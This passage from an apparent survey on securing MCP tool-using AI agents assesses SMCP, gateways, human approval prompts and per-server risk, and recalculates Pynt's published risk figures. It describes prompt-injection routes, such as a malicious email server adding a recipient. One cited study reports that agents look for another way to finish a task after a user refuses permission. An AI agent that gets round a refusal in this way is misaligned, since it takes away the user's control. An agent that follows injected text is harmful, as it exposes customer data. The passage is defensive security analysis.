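Hou and colleagues proposed SMCP but did not test it against attacks. They say they show its effectiveness with practical examples, but their evidence is one worked scenario and a table that matches 26 risks to parts of the design. For prompt injection, they claim in the table that policy checks will prevent hostile text from gaining extra privileges, but no experiment supports this. They also did not measure how many useful tasks an agent could still complete. SMCP would make it easier to establish who did what after an incident, but there is no basis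 yet for comparing its protection with that of AgentBound, CaMeL or Germline.

### Gateways

A company can apply some of these controls without changing the protocol by sending all its tool calls through a gateway. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of MCP defences, describes several gateway products that apply one set of access rules to every call and keep records. If the shop later discovers that its email server is malicious, it can look in one place for everything the agent sent to that server.

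A gateway also has access to traffic that individual servers don't. The email server has no way to check whether an address in a message came from the customer database, but a gateway that handled both calls could compare them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* suggests using gateways to remove personal data and block secrets. Simple text matching could miss data that a model has shortened or reworded, which is the same weakness as in the line check that Singh and Srinivasa tested.

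Access rules are easier to enforce. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested 18 attacks, all of which succeeded without controls. Rules at the gateway and servers stopped all 18 and still let the agent complete all 25 legitimate tasks. This result applies to violations that clear rules can describe, such as calling a forbidden tool. The study tested data flow separately.

But the gateway becomes another shared target. It can read every message and may hold the keys to every tool, so an intruder could reach the shop's code, mailbox and database without going through the email server. A wrong rule affects every user, and an outage stops every tool. GitGuardian's demonstration at Smithery showed how much one shared intermediary can expose.

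If the gateway stores no long-lasting keys, an intruder has less to steal but could still read and change messages. The company also has to block other routes to its tools, because an employee who connects a new server directly bypasses the gateway's rules and log. A gateway probably makes most sense for a company with many agents and a team to protect it, while a small business that installs one could add more risk than it removes.

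### Human approval

Several of these designs require a person's decision when rules aren't enough. In the shop, a request to send customer addresses to an unknown recipient should look suspicious, but no approval prompt would show a recipient that the server added afterwards, as postmark-mcp did.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information, for example by showing a command but not which files it would change. Some reports had both problems. The study includes only cases that ended in damage, so it can't show how often careful users prevented it.

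Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust. The study also found that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user refuses permission, so one refusal may lead to several more prompts.

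One remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often when it could act freely inside a sandbox, which would reduce 50 permission prompts in a session to 8. But the user must have set up the sandbox correctly, and as the shop's example shows, actions that are safe for the computer may still send data to the wrong person.

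Automated review can also replace some prompts, but users may not know why it allows or blocks an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a survey of 21 proposals and five commercial agents that found users often had to choose between repeated prompts and such opaque review. For the shop, the best compromise may be to ask only when data from the database is about to go to a recipient the rules don't already allow, and to show both the data and the recipient. The shop would then get few prompts on most working days, and each would be worth checking.

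### The risk of each added server

Every additional server is another one that could turn malicious or contain a serious flaw. If each has the same independent chance *p* of a problem, the chance that at least one of *n* servers has a problem is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each server has a 9% chance of having a problem, the chance that at least one does is 25% for three servers and 61% for ten. The true chance is lower if the servers share code, because their problems then tend to occur together.

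A much higher figure has circulated since July 2025, when the security company Pynt published Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*. The paper put the risk at 9% for one MCP server and 92% for ten. Pynt checked whether each server could take powerful actions, such as running code, and whether it accepted input from untrusted sources, such as email. The 9% were servers with both traits, according to the news article *MCP Poses Security Risks*, which adds that Yosef didn't disclose how he calculated the figures for larger groups. VentureBeat reported the figure for ten servers as a 92% probability of exploitation, but Pynt hadn't measured how often attackers succeed, and its chart labels the results "high-risk".

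The published figures do match a simple formula. In a group of servers, the two traits can come from different members, as when one server reads email and another runs code. Pynt reported that 72% of servers could take powerful actions, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% did both. If these are three separate groups, 78% of servers accept no untrusted input, 19% can't take powerful actions and 6% have neither trait. The chance that *n* randomly chosen servers include both traits is then:

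1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

This gives all five published figures. However, Pynt describes the 72% and the 13% as shares of all servers, which would normally include the 9% with both traits. If they do, the formula should use 0.87, 0.28 and 0.24, and the results are considerably lower.

| Servers | At least one with both traits | Pynt's published figure | Both traits somewhere, groups separate | Both traits somewhere, groups overlapping |
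|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 38% | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

Pynt may therefore have counted the servers with both traits twice, and 75% may be the better figure for ten servers. Either figure is the chance that a dangerous combination exists. To exploit one, an attacker would still have to get hostile text to the agent, and the model would have to follow it, which the most resistant models rarely do.

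The number of servers also affects how far an attack can spread. When Maloyan and Namiot tested one malicious server in groups of different sizes, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with no other servers connected and 78.3% with four others. Three servers allow six one-way transfers between servers, while ten allow 90, and data-flow rules have to cover all of them. If the shop's assistant only answers questions about orders, disconnecting the code repository removes four of the six possible transfers without affecting its work.
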